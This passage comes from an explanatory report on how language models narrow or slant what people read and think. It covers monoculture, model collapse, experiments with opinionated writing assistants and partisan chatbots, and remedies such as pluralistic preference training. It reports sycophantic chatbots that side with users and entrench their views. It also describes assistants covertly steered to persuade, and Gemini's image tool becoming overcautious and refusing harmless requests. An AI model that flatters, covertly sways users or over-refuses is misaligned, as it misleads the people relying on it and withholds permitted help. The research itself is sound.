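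A more accurate system does not necessarily solve the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analyses firms that compete for the same applicants and can either use a shared algorithm or make their own assessments. Even if the algorithm is more accurate than any firm's own assessment, the firms' hires can be worse overall when they all use it. A firm that chooses second takes the next name on the same list, whereas an independent assessment might have found a good candidate whom the algorithm ranked too low. Each firm can still have good reason to use the algorithm.

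*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss of welfare in one type of hiring market and concludes that monoculture there seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare. It leaves open whether the same is true of other types of market. But because overall welfare is a total over everyone in the market, it can stay high while a few people lose every chance of a job, the outcome that Bommasani and colleagues set out to measure.

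### Training on earlier models' answers

Narrowing could also build up over time as developers train new models on text generated by older models. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality or variety "model collapse". In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2025), Andrew Peterson describes a broader concern, "knowledge collapse", in which the information available to people gradually shrinks. This could also happen if people relied on AI answers instead of varied sources.

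Chance alone can remove rare material. Suppose one in a hundred of a model's claims mentions a local farming method, and the next model learns only from a random sample of 100 of those claims. The probability that the sample omits the method is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and if it does, no later model can recover it. Over ten such rounds, the probability of losing the method rises to more than 80%. A larger sample slows the loss, while low temperatures and top-p sampling speed it up because they discard unlikely output before it can enter a corpus.

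In this example, each generation's output completely replaces the earlier text. Developers normally keep old text and add to it, so a record of the farming method can stay in the corpus. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that the most catastrophic results in the literature are often artefacts of experiments that replace all the data.

Jarvis and colleagues argue that even a milder form of model collapse would hurt communities with little text online, because generated text can more easily exceed a small body of human writing and such communities may not be able to afford to collect more. They cite an estimate that models had generated roughly 30% of the internet by 2025. They also describe a theoretical model in which a tenfold reduction in error takes ten times as much data if people wrote all of it, but a hundred times as much if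 a tenth is synthetic. The mechanism is plausible, but theirs is a position paper and doesn't measure how much any particular language or community has lost.

The rise in diversity that Wright and colleagues measured is evidence against a general collapse so far. Most families of models produced a wider range of claims even as generated text spread across the web between 2022 and 2025. But an overall score can hide the loss of rare material, and other changes in training may have outweighed the effect of generated text.

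People can also lose variety while models improve. If everyone switched from Google's results to a typical model answering from memory, the score for the variety of claims available to them would fall from 3,110 to 940, even if that model was better than last year's. However, few people would have read all 40 pages.

### When narrower answers are better

Developers want some narrowing. If a base model names Canberra as the capital of Australia in 70% of answers and each of six wrong cities in 5%, its score is about 3.2. An assistant that always says Canberra scores 1, and only wrong answers have been lost.

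Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, count only the valid answers a model gives. They distinguish questions with a short, complete list of answers, such as the winners of a Nobel Prize, from open-ended ones, such as a request for a poem. They also separate clear questions from vague ones, such as a request for a good book, where the right answer depends on the reader.

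When Kirsten and colleagues repeatedly asked leading models to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, they always received Euclid's proof, although mathematicians know at least 200 others. One correct proof is enough to show that the statement is true, but a student who wants to learn methods for other problems would benefit from several. In another test, which asked for a famous physicist, the models wrote about only some 6% of the physicists on a Wikipedia list, most often Einstein. The low percentage is less worrying than it sounds, because most people on a long list are not famous. The concentration on Einstein is more concerning, since thousands of users may get the same example.

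The auditor also has to decide which differences count. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, argues that diversity has meaning only in relation to a stated context. When Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for love stories about a nurse, the nurse was a woman in a heterosexual relationship by default. A hundred such stories could all have different plots and still lack the variety that matters to a male nurse or a gay reader.

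Removing errors before calculating the score can distinguish a fall in errors from a loss of reasonable views. In an invented example, half of a base model's answers to a disputed question support one reasonable view, 20% support another, and the remaining 30% are split evenly among six different errors. After post-training, the errors are gone, and 95% of answers support the first view and 5% support the second.

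| | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Score for all answers | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Score for the two reasonable views only | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Most of the apparent loss is because errors have disappeared, but the second view has also become much rarer. The calculation depends on the auditor correctly identifying errors. An auditor who relies only on well-known English sources may mistake a claim found only in a local-language archive for an error, and would then count its disappearance as an improvement.

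## Testing what narrowed or slanted answers do to users

A model can drop a view from its answers without changing anyone's mind, because its users may hear the view elsewhere or ignore the answer. So an auditor has to run experiments on people to find out how narrowed or slanted answers affect them. The experiments have to answer three questions, and each needs a different comparison.

| Question | Experiment | Control group |
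|---|---|---|
| What does a user see? | Give people a topic to look up and record what they ask and read | People who use another source, such as web search |
| Do the user's views or writing change? | Assign people at random to a slanted AI and measure their views or writing afterwards | People with a neutral AI, to isolate the slant, and people with no AI, to measure the whole effect |
| Do people become more alike? | Have many people do one task with the same AI and compare their results with one another | An equally large group without AI, or with several different AIs |

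Whether answers are one-sided, whether they change users' opinions and whether they change how divided a population is are separate questions, and each needs its own test. Someone can read a one-sided answer and keep their opinion. If everyone's opinion shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the population remains as divided as before.

### What people see

Comparing models' answers with search results leaves out the user, who chooses what to ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (2024), Nikhil Sharma, Vera Liao and Ziang Xiao therefore had some participants look up a disputed topic with ordinary web search and others with a conversational system built on a language model. Those using the conversational system asked more questions that favoured the opinion they already held, and the imbalance grew when the system shared that opinion. A biased question can still get a balanced answer,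 so this is stronger evidence about what people look for than about what they read.

### Suggestions that take a side

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known test of whether AI changes users' views, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The rest received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. The task took about six minutes.

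In the unaided group, 28% of sentences argued that social media is good. People with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to write such a sentence. This figure comes from a logistic regression, so it is probably an odds ratio, which would put their share at about 44% rather than 57%. The critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

Jakesch and colleagues then asked participants for their own opinion. Social media was good for society according to 35% of the unaided group and 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. To compare such effects, researchers often use Cohen's d:

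d = (average of one group − average of the other) / standard deviation

In the survey, the effect size (d) was 0.22 with the favourable assistant and 0.19 with the critical one. A d of 0.22 means that if people from the two groups were paired at random, the person who had used the favourable assistant would have the more positive view in roughly 56% of pairs, compared with 50% if the assistant had no effect. The effect on the posts was larger, at 0.5. Jakesch and colleagues call that large, although by the usual convention it is medium.

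The two assistants shifted opinions in opposite directions, so merely having an assistant can't explain the result. Laziness explains only part of it. The effect on writing was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it remained among those who took four to six minutes. Only 10% of participants whose views matched the assistant's slant, and 30% of those whose views did not, noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced.

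Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues ran two larger experiments with 2,582 people in total. Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, according to the abstract reprinted in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, about which people often have firmer opinions than they do about social media. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

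In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how suggestions have this effect by interviewing 19 people who had just written a post with a slanted assistant. They replayed each session so that the writer could comment on it. Several said that a suggestion had interrupted a thought they were still forming. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Others argued against a suggestion they disliked, so the assistant still influenced what they wrote about. Participants felt in control throughout because they could delete anything.

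Bhat and colleagues then sorted the text from 1,291 sessions of Jakesch and colleagues' 2023 experiment into 20 topics, so this part of the work is a reanalysis, not an independent replication. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' writing. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had 3.97 times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words.

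Those odds probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the user had started. Someone who began a sentence about bullying would get suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal". Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, and people with the critical assistant still wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without one.

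Bias in a model's suggestions does not always pass into users' writing. Thiemo Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) had 231 students write peer reviews in German, some with suggestions from language models, and found no significant difference in gender bias between reviews written with and without them. Nobody had instructed the models to be biased. The sample was also small for a comparison of five groups, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

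### Conversations with a partisan chatbot

People who talk to a chatbot can question it, which may make them harder to influence. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, gave 299 American Democrats and Republicans a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5 without telling them it might be biased. Before and after exchanging at least three messages with the chatbot, participants gave their opinions on little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than a standard marriage.

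The table shows how far opinions moved, in log-odds, compared with those of people who used the neutral chatbot. A positive figure is a move in the conservative direction.

| Who usually supports the position | Participants | Liberal chatbot | Conservative chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | −0.85 | +0.98 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | −0.79 | +0.19 (not significant) |
| Liberals | Democrats | +0.01 (not significant) | +1.44 |
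| Liberals | Republicans | +0.20 (not significant) | +1.42 |

Five of the eight differences are significant. The largest, 1.44, means the odds of a more conservative shift were about four times as high. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the conservative chatbot had little effect on Republicans' support for conservative positions because that support was already high.

The other two null results were on positions that liberals usually support. There, the neutral chatbot itself moved both parties to the left, so the liberal chatbot had little room to move them further. This shift also makes the conservative chatbot's effect harder to interpret, because that chatbot could have left opinions unchanged and still produced a large difference from the neutral group. A control group that read about the subject without AI would show how far each chatbot had moved people.

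In another task, participants played a mayor who divides money among four services, and the chatbot commented on their plan. Democrats with the conservative chatbot cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans with the liberal chatbot cut public safety by 6.6 points and gave education 5.0 points more. Of the 16 comparisons with the neutral chatbot, 12 were statistically significant.

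The results for public safety spending show why the control group matters. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot raised this spending by 3.0 points, and the confidence interval excluded zero. Yet this rise did not differ significantly from the change among Democrats who used the neutral chatbot (p = 0.13). With only a before-and-after comparison, a reader would have attributed the whole rise to the chatbot's bias.

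About 54% of the people with a slanted chatbot recognised its bias. Fisher and colleagues found no sign that recognising it protected them, although the sample was too small to rule out some protection. The chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques but emphasised different considerations, such as security for the conservative one and fairness for the liberal one.

In the budget task, people whose chatbot opposed their party showed the largest average changes. A slanted chatbot can therefore expose people to arguments from the other side. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand did this deliberately in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), where GPT-4 argued against a conspiracy theory each person believed in. A control group discussed an unrelated subject with it. The conversations about the conspiracy theory reduced belief in it by about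 20% on average.

### Whether people's writing becomes more alike

Persuasion experiments compare the averages of groups, but to test whether people become more alike, researchers have to compare the members of a group with one another. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser did this in 2024 with 293 people who wrote very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises the result: the ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more similar, so readers of the whole collection got less variety.

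Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found a similar loss of variety in essays people wrote with InstructGPT, but not in essays written with GPT-3, a base model. This fits the evidence that post-training narrows answers. The text people typed themselves stayed as varied as before, so the loss came from the model's contributions. In *Reactive Writers*, by contrast, the suggestions appeared to influence the users' own words, possibly because the assistants in that study argued one side of a question.

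*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested whether AI reduces differences between cultures. The researchers recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States who had lived in their country all their lives. Each participant wrote four short texts in English, one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and one asking a boss for leave. Some participants received suggestions from GPT-4o, which was not instructed to favour either culture.

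The average cosine similarity between an Indian and an American text on the same subject was 0.48 without AI and 0.54 with it. AI shifted Indian texts towards unaided American ones (d = 0.22) more than it shifted American texts towards unaided Indian ones (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and the difference between them is even smaller. Texts also became more alike within each country.

The significance tests in this study make the results look more certain than they are. Agarwal and colleagues pair every Indian text with every American text on the same subject and treat each of the thousands of resulting similarity scores as an independent observation. But the scores come from 118 people, and one unusual writer affects dozens of them. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) also raises a concern about the measure, arguing in its title that cosine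 similarity responds first to length. This is a smaller problem here because the texts in all four groups were of similar length.

The requests for leave are a useful check because they mention no dishes or festivals that would reveal the writer's country. A classifier correctly identified the country for 82.9% of the requests written without AI, but only 60% of those written with it. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time in both cases.

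The content of the texts changed too. Indians who wrote about Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while the texts written with AI referred more often to family gatherings and happiness in general. The evidence that people chose different subjects is weaker. Three of the 24 Indians writing without AI (12.5%) chose Christmas as their favourite festival, as did five of the 36 writing with it (13.9%). The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without AI and 44% with it, a difference that could easily be chance in groups of this size.

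A more recent experiment suggests that the effect depends on when in the writing process people use AI. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) asked native and non-native speakers of English to write metaphors. Without AI, the non-native speakers contributed more variety. When AI supplied the ideas, variety fell in both groups and the non-native speakers' advantage was no longer detectable. When people came up with the ideas themselves and AI only refined them, both the variety and the advantage remained.

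AI ideas also earned most writers higher ratings, so people had a personal reason to use them despite the group's loss of variety. Non-native speakers were an exception when they worked in their own language, which improved both their ratings and the group's variety.

*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that most such experiments leave the person in charge of the text and have AI make suggestions. They provide less evidence about people who edit AI-written drafts, and they don't usually test whether different assistants would preserve variety. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes a suitable design for testing this, comparing writers with no AI, one general assistant or two specialised ones.

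### A different slant for each user

These experiments mostly give everyone in a group the same assistant. Commercial chatbots can remember a user's preferences and tend to agree with the user, so each person may get a different slant. For example, if three people rate a policy 2, 5 and 8 out of 10 before using a chatbot, it may give the first person more critical answers about the policy than the third.

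| The chatbot | Ratings afterwards | Average | Gap between highest and lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| has no effect | 2, 5, 8 | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| moves everyone a tenth of the way towards 8 | 2.6, 5.3, 8 | 5.3 | 5.4 |
| raises every rating by 0.3 | 2.3, 5.3, 8.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| strengthens each person's own view | 1.7, 5, 8.3 | 5.0 | 6.6 |

If an experiment reported only the average rating, readers could not tell whether the chatbot had brought people closer together or raised every rating equally. The average would also hide the effect of a chatbot that agreed with everyone. Peter and colleagues warn that personalisation can create echo chambers even narrower than the range of views that models generally present. A chatbot that agrees with its users could therefore narrow what each person reads while the population becomes more divided.

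In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss personal conflicts with an AI that either took their side or did not. Those whose AI took their side became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly. This is good evidence that agreement can entrench a person's view of a quarrel, but the experiments did not test whether it also entrenches political opinions.

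In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Using personal details to tailor arguments to each person made little difference to how persuasive the models were. Training and instructing the models to be persuasive mattered much more.

### The race people attribute to AI

A slanted answer's influence may also depend on how much people trust its source. *The Perceived Whiteness of Artificial Intelligence* (Gamez-Djokic and Waytz, 2026) investigated whether people attribute a race to AI and whether this is related to trust. Dolan (2026) describes the experiments in *People project a specific racial identity onto artificial intelligence, study finds*. In one, 459 American adults, equally divided among White, Black, Asian and Hispanic or Latino, chose the racial group they associated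 with each of six technologies, including AI, chatbots and self-driving cars. On average, they chose White for 72% of the technologies.

Giving people a list of races may lead them to name one when they otherwise wouldn't, so Gamez-Djokic and Waytz asked another 465 people to answer in their own words. These participants named a race for 75% of the technologies, and 71% of those answers were White, or about 53% of all answers. The pattern did not depend on the participant's own race.

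People who associated AI with Whiteness also tended to trust its recommendations more. The association may increase trust, since many people link Whiteness with high status and technical skill. But people who already trust AI may also be more inclined to give it a high-status identity. In a related test, participants assigned less intellectually demanding work to a system described as trained on data from Black and Latino adults than to one described as trained on data from White adults. This is more direct evidence of prejudice because the systems differed only in their descriptions.

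The pattern may not hold for chatbots with a visible race. GW Today's *In Interactions with AI, Does Race Matter?* describes an experiment with three sales chatbots that differed only in whether their cartoon avatar was White, Asian or Black. Customers rated the Black avatar highest for competence and warmth, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Scientific American's *Do robots have a race problem?* reports that researchers disagree about whether racial bias towards robots persists outside the laboratory.

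### Effects after the first session

Jakesch and colleagues and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only in the same session that people used the AI. Other researchers have followed up with participants later. Costello and colleagues found that the reduction in conspiracy beliefs was still there after two months, while Hackenburg and colleagues found that only about two fifths of the immediate effect remained after one month. These last two teams set out to persuade people with arguments, so neither result shows how long the effect of a slanted writing suggestion lasts.

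Researchers also can't estimate the effect of a year's use by multiplying the effect of one session. The effects of repeated suggestions may add up, but people also meet other arguments and may learn to discount a source. Even within one session, two of Bhat and colleagues' participants came to trust the assistant so much that they accepted suggestions without reading them to the end, while three became increasingly frustrated with it.

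The experiments also used a stronger slant than most people encounter. In Jakesch and colleagues' study, 86% of the full sentences the assistants suggested supported the side the researchers had chosen, whereas tests of ordinary models find balanced answers on many issues. A weaker slant will probably have less effect in one conversation, but a popular product can repeat it in millions. The models in the main persuasion experiments, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, are obsolete, and newer ones may be more persuasive.

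Studies outside the laboratory cover longer periods but mostly examine writing. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions on Change.org before and after the site added an AI writing tool, and found that they became more alike but no more successful. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* also cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Zhivar Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models made writing more uniform but left its core content the same, so more uniform writing does not by itself show that people think more alike.

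A longer experiment on opinions is feasible. In 2025, researchers at MIT and OpenAI assigned 981 people to different ways of using ChatGPT for four weeks, though they measured loneliness and dependence rather than political views. A similar trial could give people chatbots with the mild slants found in real products, include a group without a chatbot, and ask everyone for their opinions again several months after it ended.

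## Choosing a remedy and checking that it works

A developer can try to correct slanted or narrow answers by changing the corpus, the training or the product. Changing the corpus takes longest, because someone has to collect new text and train a model on it. A new instruction to the model takes minutes to write but can only bring out what the model has already learned. Neither changes other companies' models, so some researchers also propose remedies for the whole supply of models.

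### Adding text from communities

Loosening a filter recovers only text that was already on the web, and many languages have little there, so some communities record or write new material. Axios' *Mozilla establishes AI data-sharing collective* (2025) describes a platform for such data, which opened with more than 30,000 hours of speech in 300 languages. That averages about 100 hours per language, or roughly a million words, compared with the trillions in a modern corpus.

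A small collection can still help with a specific task. *The Esethu Framework*, a 2025 paper on data in languages with few digital resources, describes a new speech collection in isiXhosa, a South African language. It reports that fine-tuning on this collection improved speech recognition by 4.6% in the best case. That figure measures how well a model recognises words, not the views it expresses. In pretraining, a collection of ten million words would make up one millionth of a ten-trillion-word corpus. The developer can repeat the collection, at the risk that the model memorises it, or save it for fine-tuning.

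Contributors also have to decide who may use their data. *Swivuriso* (2025), a paper on a South African speech dataset, argues that unrestricted openness can reinforce existing inequities. For example, a foreign company could build a product from donated recordings and sell it back to the people who made them. Under the Nwulite Obodo licence, which *Mafoko* (2025) uses for a collection of South African terminology, access depends on who the user is, and commercial users from outside developing regions must reinvest. Revenue from the Esethu licence funds more data and local jobs.

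According to the Mozilla Foundation, contributors to Mozilla's platform set the terms, keep their rights and receive the whole fee, while buyers pay the platform an additional 5%. Pangeanic (2026), one of the sellers, announced that paid datasets became available on 30 July 2026, so contributors have had little time to find out how much they will earn.

The commentary *Can data collectives help strengthen vulnerable cultures in the face of AI?* warns that restricting access to such data can backfire, because a developer who finds the terms too expensive or complicated may leave the language out. Consent is also hard to withdraw, because a contributor can stop future downloads but usually can't remove the data's influence from a model without retraining it.

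### Training on more than one set of preferences

Preference training can reward only the answers that raters see. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would prefer an answer that affirms their faith, but raters can't express that preference if the model gives them only secular answers to choose from.

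Researchers, most of them at Meta, tested 21 models on everyday requests and classified the answers using the two value scales of the Inglehart–Welzel map. When models generated four answers to a request independently, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Telling each model to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised these shares to 60% and 53%. Models trained with four standard methods also learned these values better from the more varied sets. The team used this approach to collect 233,319 comparisons from people in five countries, and other developers can now use the data.

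The team also surveyed 15,000 people and reports that the models' English answers match only 41% of human preferences. That figure is less reliable because each person saw only 20 requests, about 14 of which concerned these two scales, so a person's position on each scale depends on roughly seven choices. With so few choices, chance alone would spread out people's measured positions, but it would not explain why traditional answers were missing from the models' sets.

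Even with varied answers, an ordinary reward model averages the raters' preferences. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) finds that this disadvantages minority groups, though only in controlled data. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, instead trains a separate reward model for each group and improves the result for the group with the lowest reward:

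maximise: the minimum over groups *u* of [average reward for *u* − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)]

In an invented example, group A supplies 80% of the raters and group B 20%.

| Answer | Reward for A | Reward for B | Average over raters | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9.0 | 2.0 | 7.6 | 2.0 |
| Q | 7.0 | 6.0 | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| R | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 6.1 |

Ignoring the penalty, averaging favours P and MaxMin favours R. Choosing R over Q lowers group A's score by 0.9 points to raise group B's by 0.1. *APPA* (2026) criticises MaxMin for concentrating each update on the worst-off group, and instead gives every group a weight that changes during training.

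The rewards also need a common scale. Comparisons within a group determine only the gaps between the rewards for different answers. Adding 3 to all of group B's rewards would therefore fit its choices equally well, but would make group A look worse off for every answer except P. A developer has to justify how it compares the groups before claiming to help the most disadvantaged one.

MaxMin works poorly for small groups. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) tested it on film reviews, where the majority preferred positive reviews and the minority preferred short ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. The paper's alternative trains one layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and a small final part on each group's own. In the experiments, it won up to 20% more often than MaxMin. The advantage depends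 on the groups sharing some preferences. A taste for short reviews is also much easier to learn than a religious outlook. The developer has to know or guess each rater's group, which may mean asking about religion or ethnicity.

*Modular Pluralism* (2024) leaves the main model unchanged and adds smaller "community" models, each fine-tuned on one community's text. The main experiments used six, trained on left, centre and right news and social media. The system can work in three ways, one for each kind of pluralism:

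- To give an overview, every community model comments on the question and the main model summarises the comments.
- To answer from one perspective, the main model selects the comment that fits it best.
- To match a population, the main model assigns probabilities to the answers after reading each comment, and the system averages them using each community's share of the population.

If one community makes up 60% of a population and its comment leads to a 90% probability of "agree", while the other community's comment leads to 20%, the weighted average is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20% = 62%.

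The method increased coverage of a list of relevant values by 68.5% on average. Its advantage over asking for diverse perspectives varied. When ChatGPT had to say whether a value supported or opposed an action, the community models raised its accuracy from 65.9% to 73.0% if "either" was also a possible answer, but only from 85.1% to 85.5% if it wasn't.

Running six extra models makes each answer slower and more expensive. Each community's model also needs enough text to train on, so the method is least useful for communities with little writing online. A model trained on right-wing news may also represent the views of editors better than those of conservative voters. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains one small model to give several viewpoints. This avoids the extra models, but a developer can no longer add a community by plugging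 in another model.

### Asking for several answers at once

Changing the prompt costs much less than retraining. Verbalised sampling, the method that Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose against typicality bias, works as follows:

1. The prompt asks for, say, five answers and the probability of each.
2. The model writes the five answers with its estimates.
3. The software shows all five or picks one, either at random or according to the stated probabilities.
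4. To get rarer answers, the prompt can ask only for those with a probability below a threshold, such as 10%.

After post-training, one joke about coffee may be by far the most likely reply to a request for a joke. But the most likely reply to a request for five jokes is a list that contains several different ones. The researchers measured variety as 100% minus the average cosine similarity between answers.

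| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Asking for a list with probabilities made variety 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with ordinary prompts, but asking for a plain list accounts for 59 to 89% of that improvement. In human ratings, nearly all the improvement came from adding the probabilities. On a scale from 1 to 4, raters scored the variety of stories at 2.74 with ordinary prompts, 2.76 with a plain list and 3.06 with probabilities.

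*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that verbalised sampling does about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o's coverage was 92.8% with the plain request and 87.2% with verbalised sampling, while a small Llama model's was 92.4% and 93.8%. In *UnpredictaBench* (2026), asking for lists consistently improved the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 but made a very small Llama model worse on nearly every measure.

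The method generates about five times as much text if the product shows only one answer, and writing quality fell in smaller models. Producing five different jokes also doesn't prove that the method can produce five different viewpoints. The Meta experiment is better evidence of varied viewpoints, because its prompt brought traditional values into the answers. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that varying the language in which a model reasons also broadens the cultural knowledge and values it expresses.

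A prompt can't recover knowledge that the model never learned, but retrieval can supply it. Instructions also don't always correct what the model has learned. In *StereoTales*, an instruction forbidding stereotypes left most of the harmful associations in place.

### Keeping many different models

If models increasingly learn from one another's output, a remedy for one model may not last. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (December 2025) tested whether having several models slows the decline caused by training on model output. They divided the same Wikipedia text at random among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model. In each round, the models generated new text, which the researchers mixed together and divided among the models for the next round of training.

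The measure was perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. A single model did best at first because it had all the data. Over ten rounds, a group of four models had the best average. The group of 16 started badly but improved, and with a model almost three times as large, 16 became the best group size.

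Hodel and West suggest that each model can learn from the others what it has lost. With more models, each one also trains on less generated text, which helps once that text has become poor. They report that this reduction can't fully explain the result. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in each round narrowed the gaps between groups but hardly changed the best number of models.

This is good evidence that variety among models can slow collapse under these conditions, but commercial models are thousands of times larger and their developers keep far more human text in the training data. The experiment also gave its models random slices of Wikipedia, which don't represent the knowledge of different communities. Hodel and West recommend monitoring how similar models are and subsidising models that serve minority communities. Users would get somewhat worse results at first, since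 the divided models in the experiment began with worse performance.

### What the public can decide

All these remedies leave someone to choose which perspectives matter. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, gave part of that choice to the public. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how 1,002 American adults proposed 1,127 rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes. After the organisers removed duplicates and unusable proposals, 275 remained. Software sorted the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each rule by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement:

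consensus = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

The organisers added rules from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, which set the threshold at 0.723. A rule that 95% of one group and 70% of the other agreed with would score 0.665 and be excluded, although about 86% of all voters would support it, given the groups' sizes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of rule by the majority, but the formula is stricter because either large group can block a rule. It still doesn't protect a small community, since one that made up 2% of the sample would have about 20 members, too few to block a rule. The organisers also screened out people unfamiliar with generative AI and couldn't balance the sample by race.

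Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness rating (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness rating (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

The public model scored lower for bias than the other model in all nine categories of BBQ. The harmlessness gap was barely significant, and implies that raters preferred the other model about 53% of the time. The public model's answers to opinion polls matched those of every American political group 2 to 3 points less closely than the other model's did, probably because it declined more questions. It was more forthcoming on factual controversies, and explained why the moon landing was real when the other model refused to answer.

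The public's rules therefore did little or no harm to performance and may have reduced bias. There was only one model per constitution, so some of the difference could be due to chance, and BBQ tests a narrow skill. Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model followed the public's rules. *C3AI* (2025) noted the same gap in research on constitutional AI.

*Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Gray and colleagues, 2024) argues that a "participatory ceiling" limits what communities can influence when one model serves everyone. Anthropic's participants could vote on the rules, but not on the training data, the uses of the model or whether to release it. The paper attributes the ceiling to companies having little incentive to share control, and to general-purpose models forcing people to discuss abstract values. For example, a teacher can judge a tutoring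 tool for a particular classroom more easily than whether "being respectful" matters more than "conveying clear intentions".

"Participation in the Age of Foundation Models" proposes a "subfloor" between the foundation model and the finished product, where organisations in one field share data, standards and audits. In its example of software that transcribes medical appointments, patient groups pool recordings of African American Language and immigrants' accents, fine-tune a shared speech model and decide which errors to look for. Patients and staff at each clinic then decide whether they want the tool.

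The plan would give communities real decisions to make, but its case studies are hypothetical. The groups would need money, and would still depend on a company that could change or withdraw the underlying model. The plan also offers little to someone who asks a general chatbot about marriage or religion, because that conversation doesn't belong to any one field.

### Gemini's failed correction

A reasonable remedy can cause a new fault, as when Gemini's image generator drew Nazi-era soldiers as people of colour in February 2024. Google had tuned the system to show a range of people. When a user asks for a football player or someone walking a dog without saying who should appear, always drawing the same kind of person would reproduce a bias. But the system varied people's race even when the request had already determined it. Gizmodo (2024) also described pictures of Black Vikings and an apparent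 refusal to draw white people.

In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, published on 23 February, Raghavan (2024) blamed Gemini's failures on its tuning and on the model becoming far more cautious than Google intended and refusing harmless requests. Raghavan, then a senior vice president, said Google had not meant to exclude any group. The company stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people and promised extensive testing before restoring the feature. Raghavan didn't say whether the "tuning" had changed the model or the instructions it received.

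In a note to staff, which Michigan Public (2024) reported, Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai promised better evaluations and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail. A test before release should have included at least three kinds of request:

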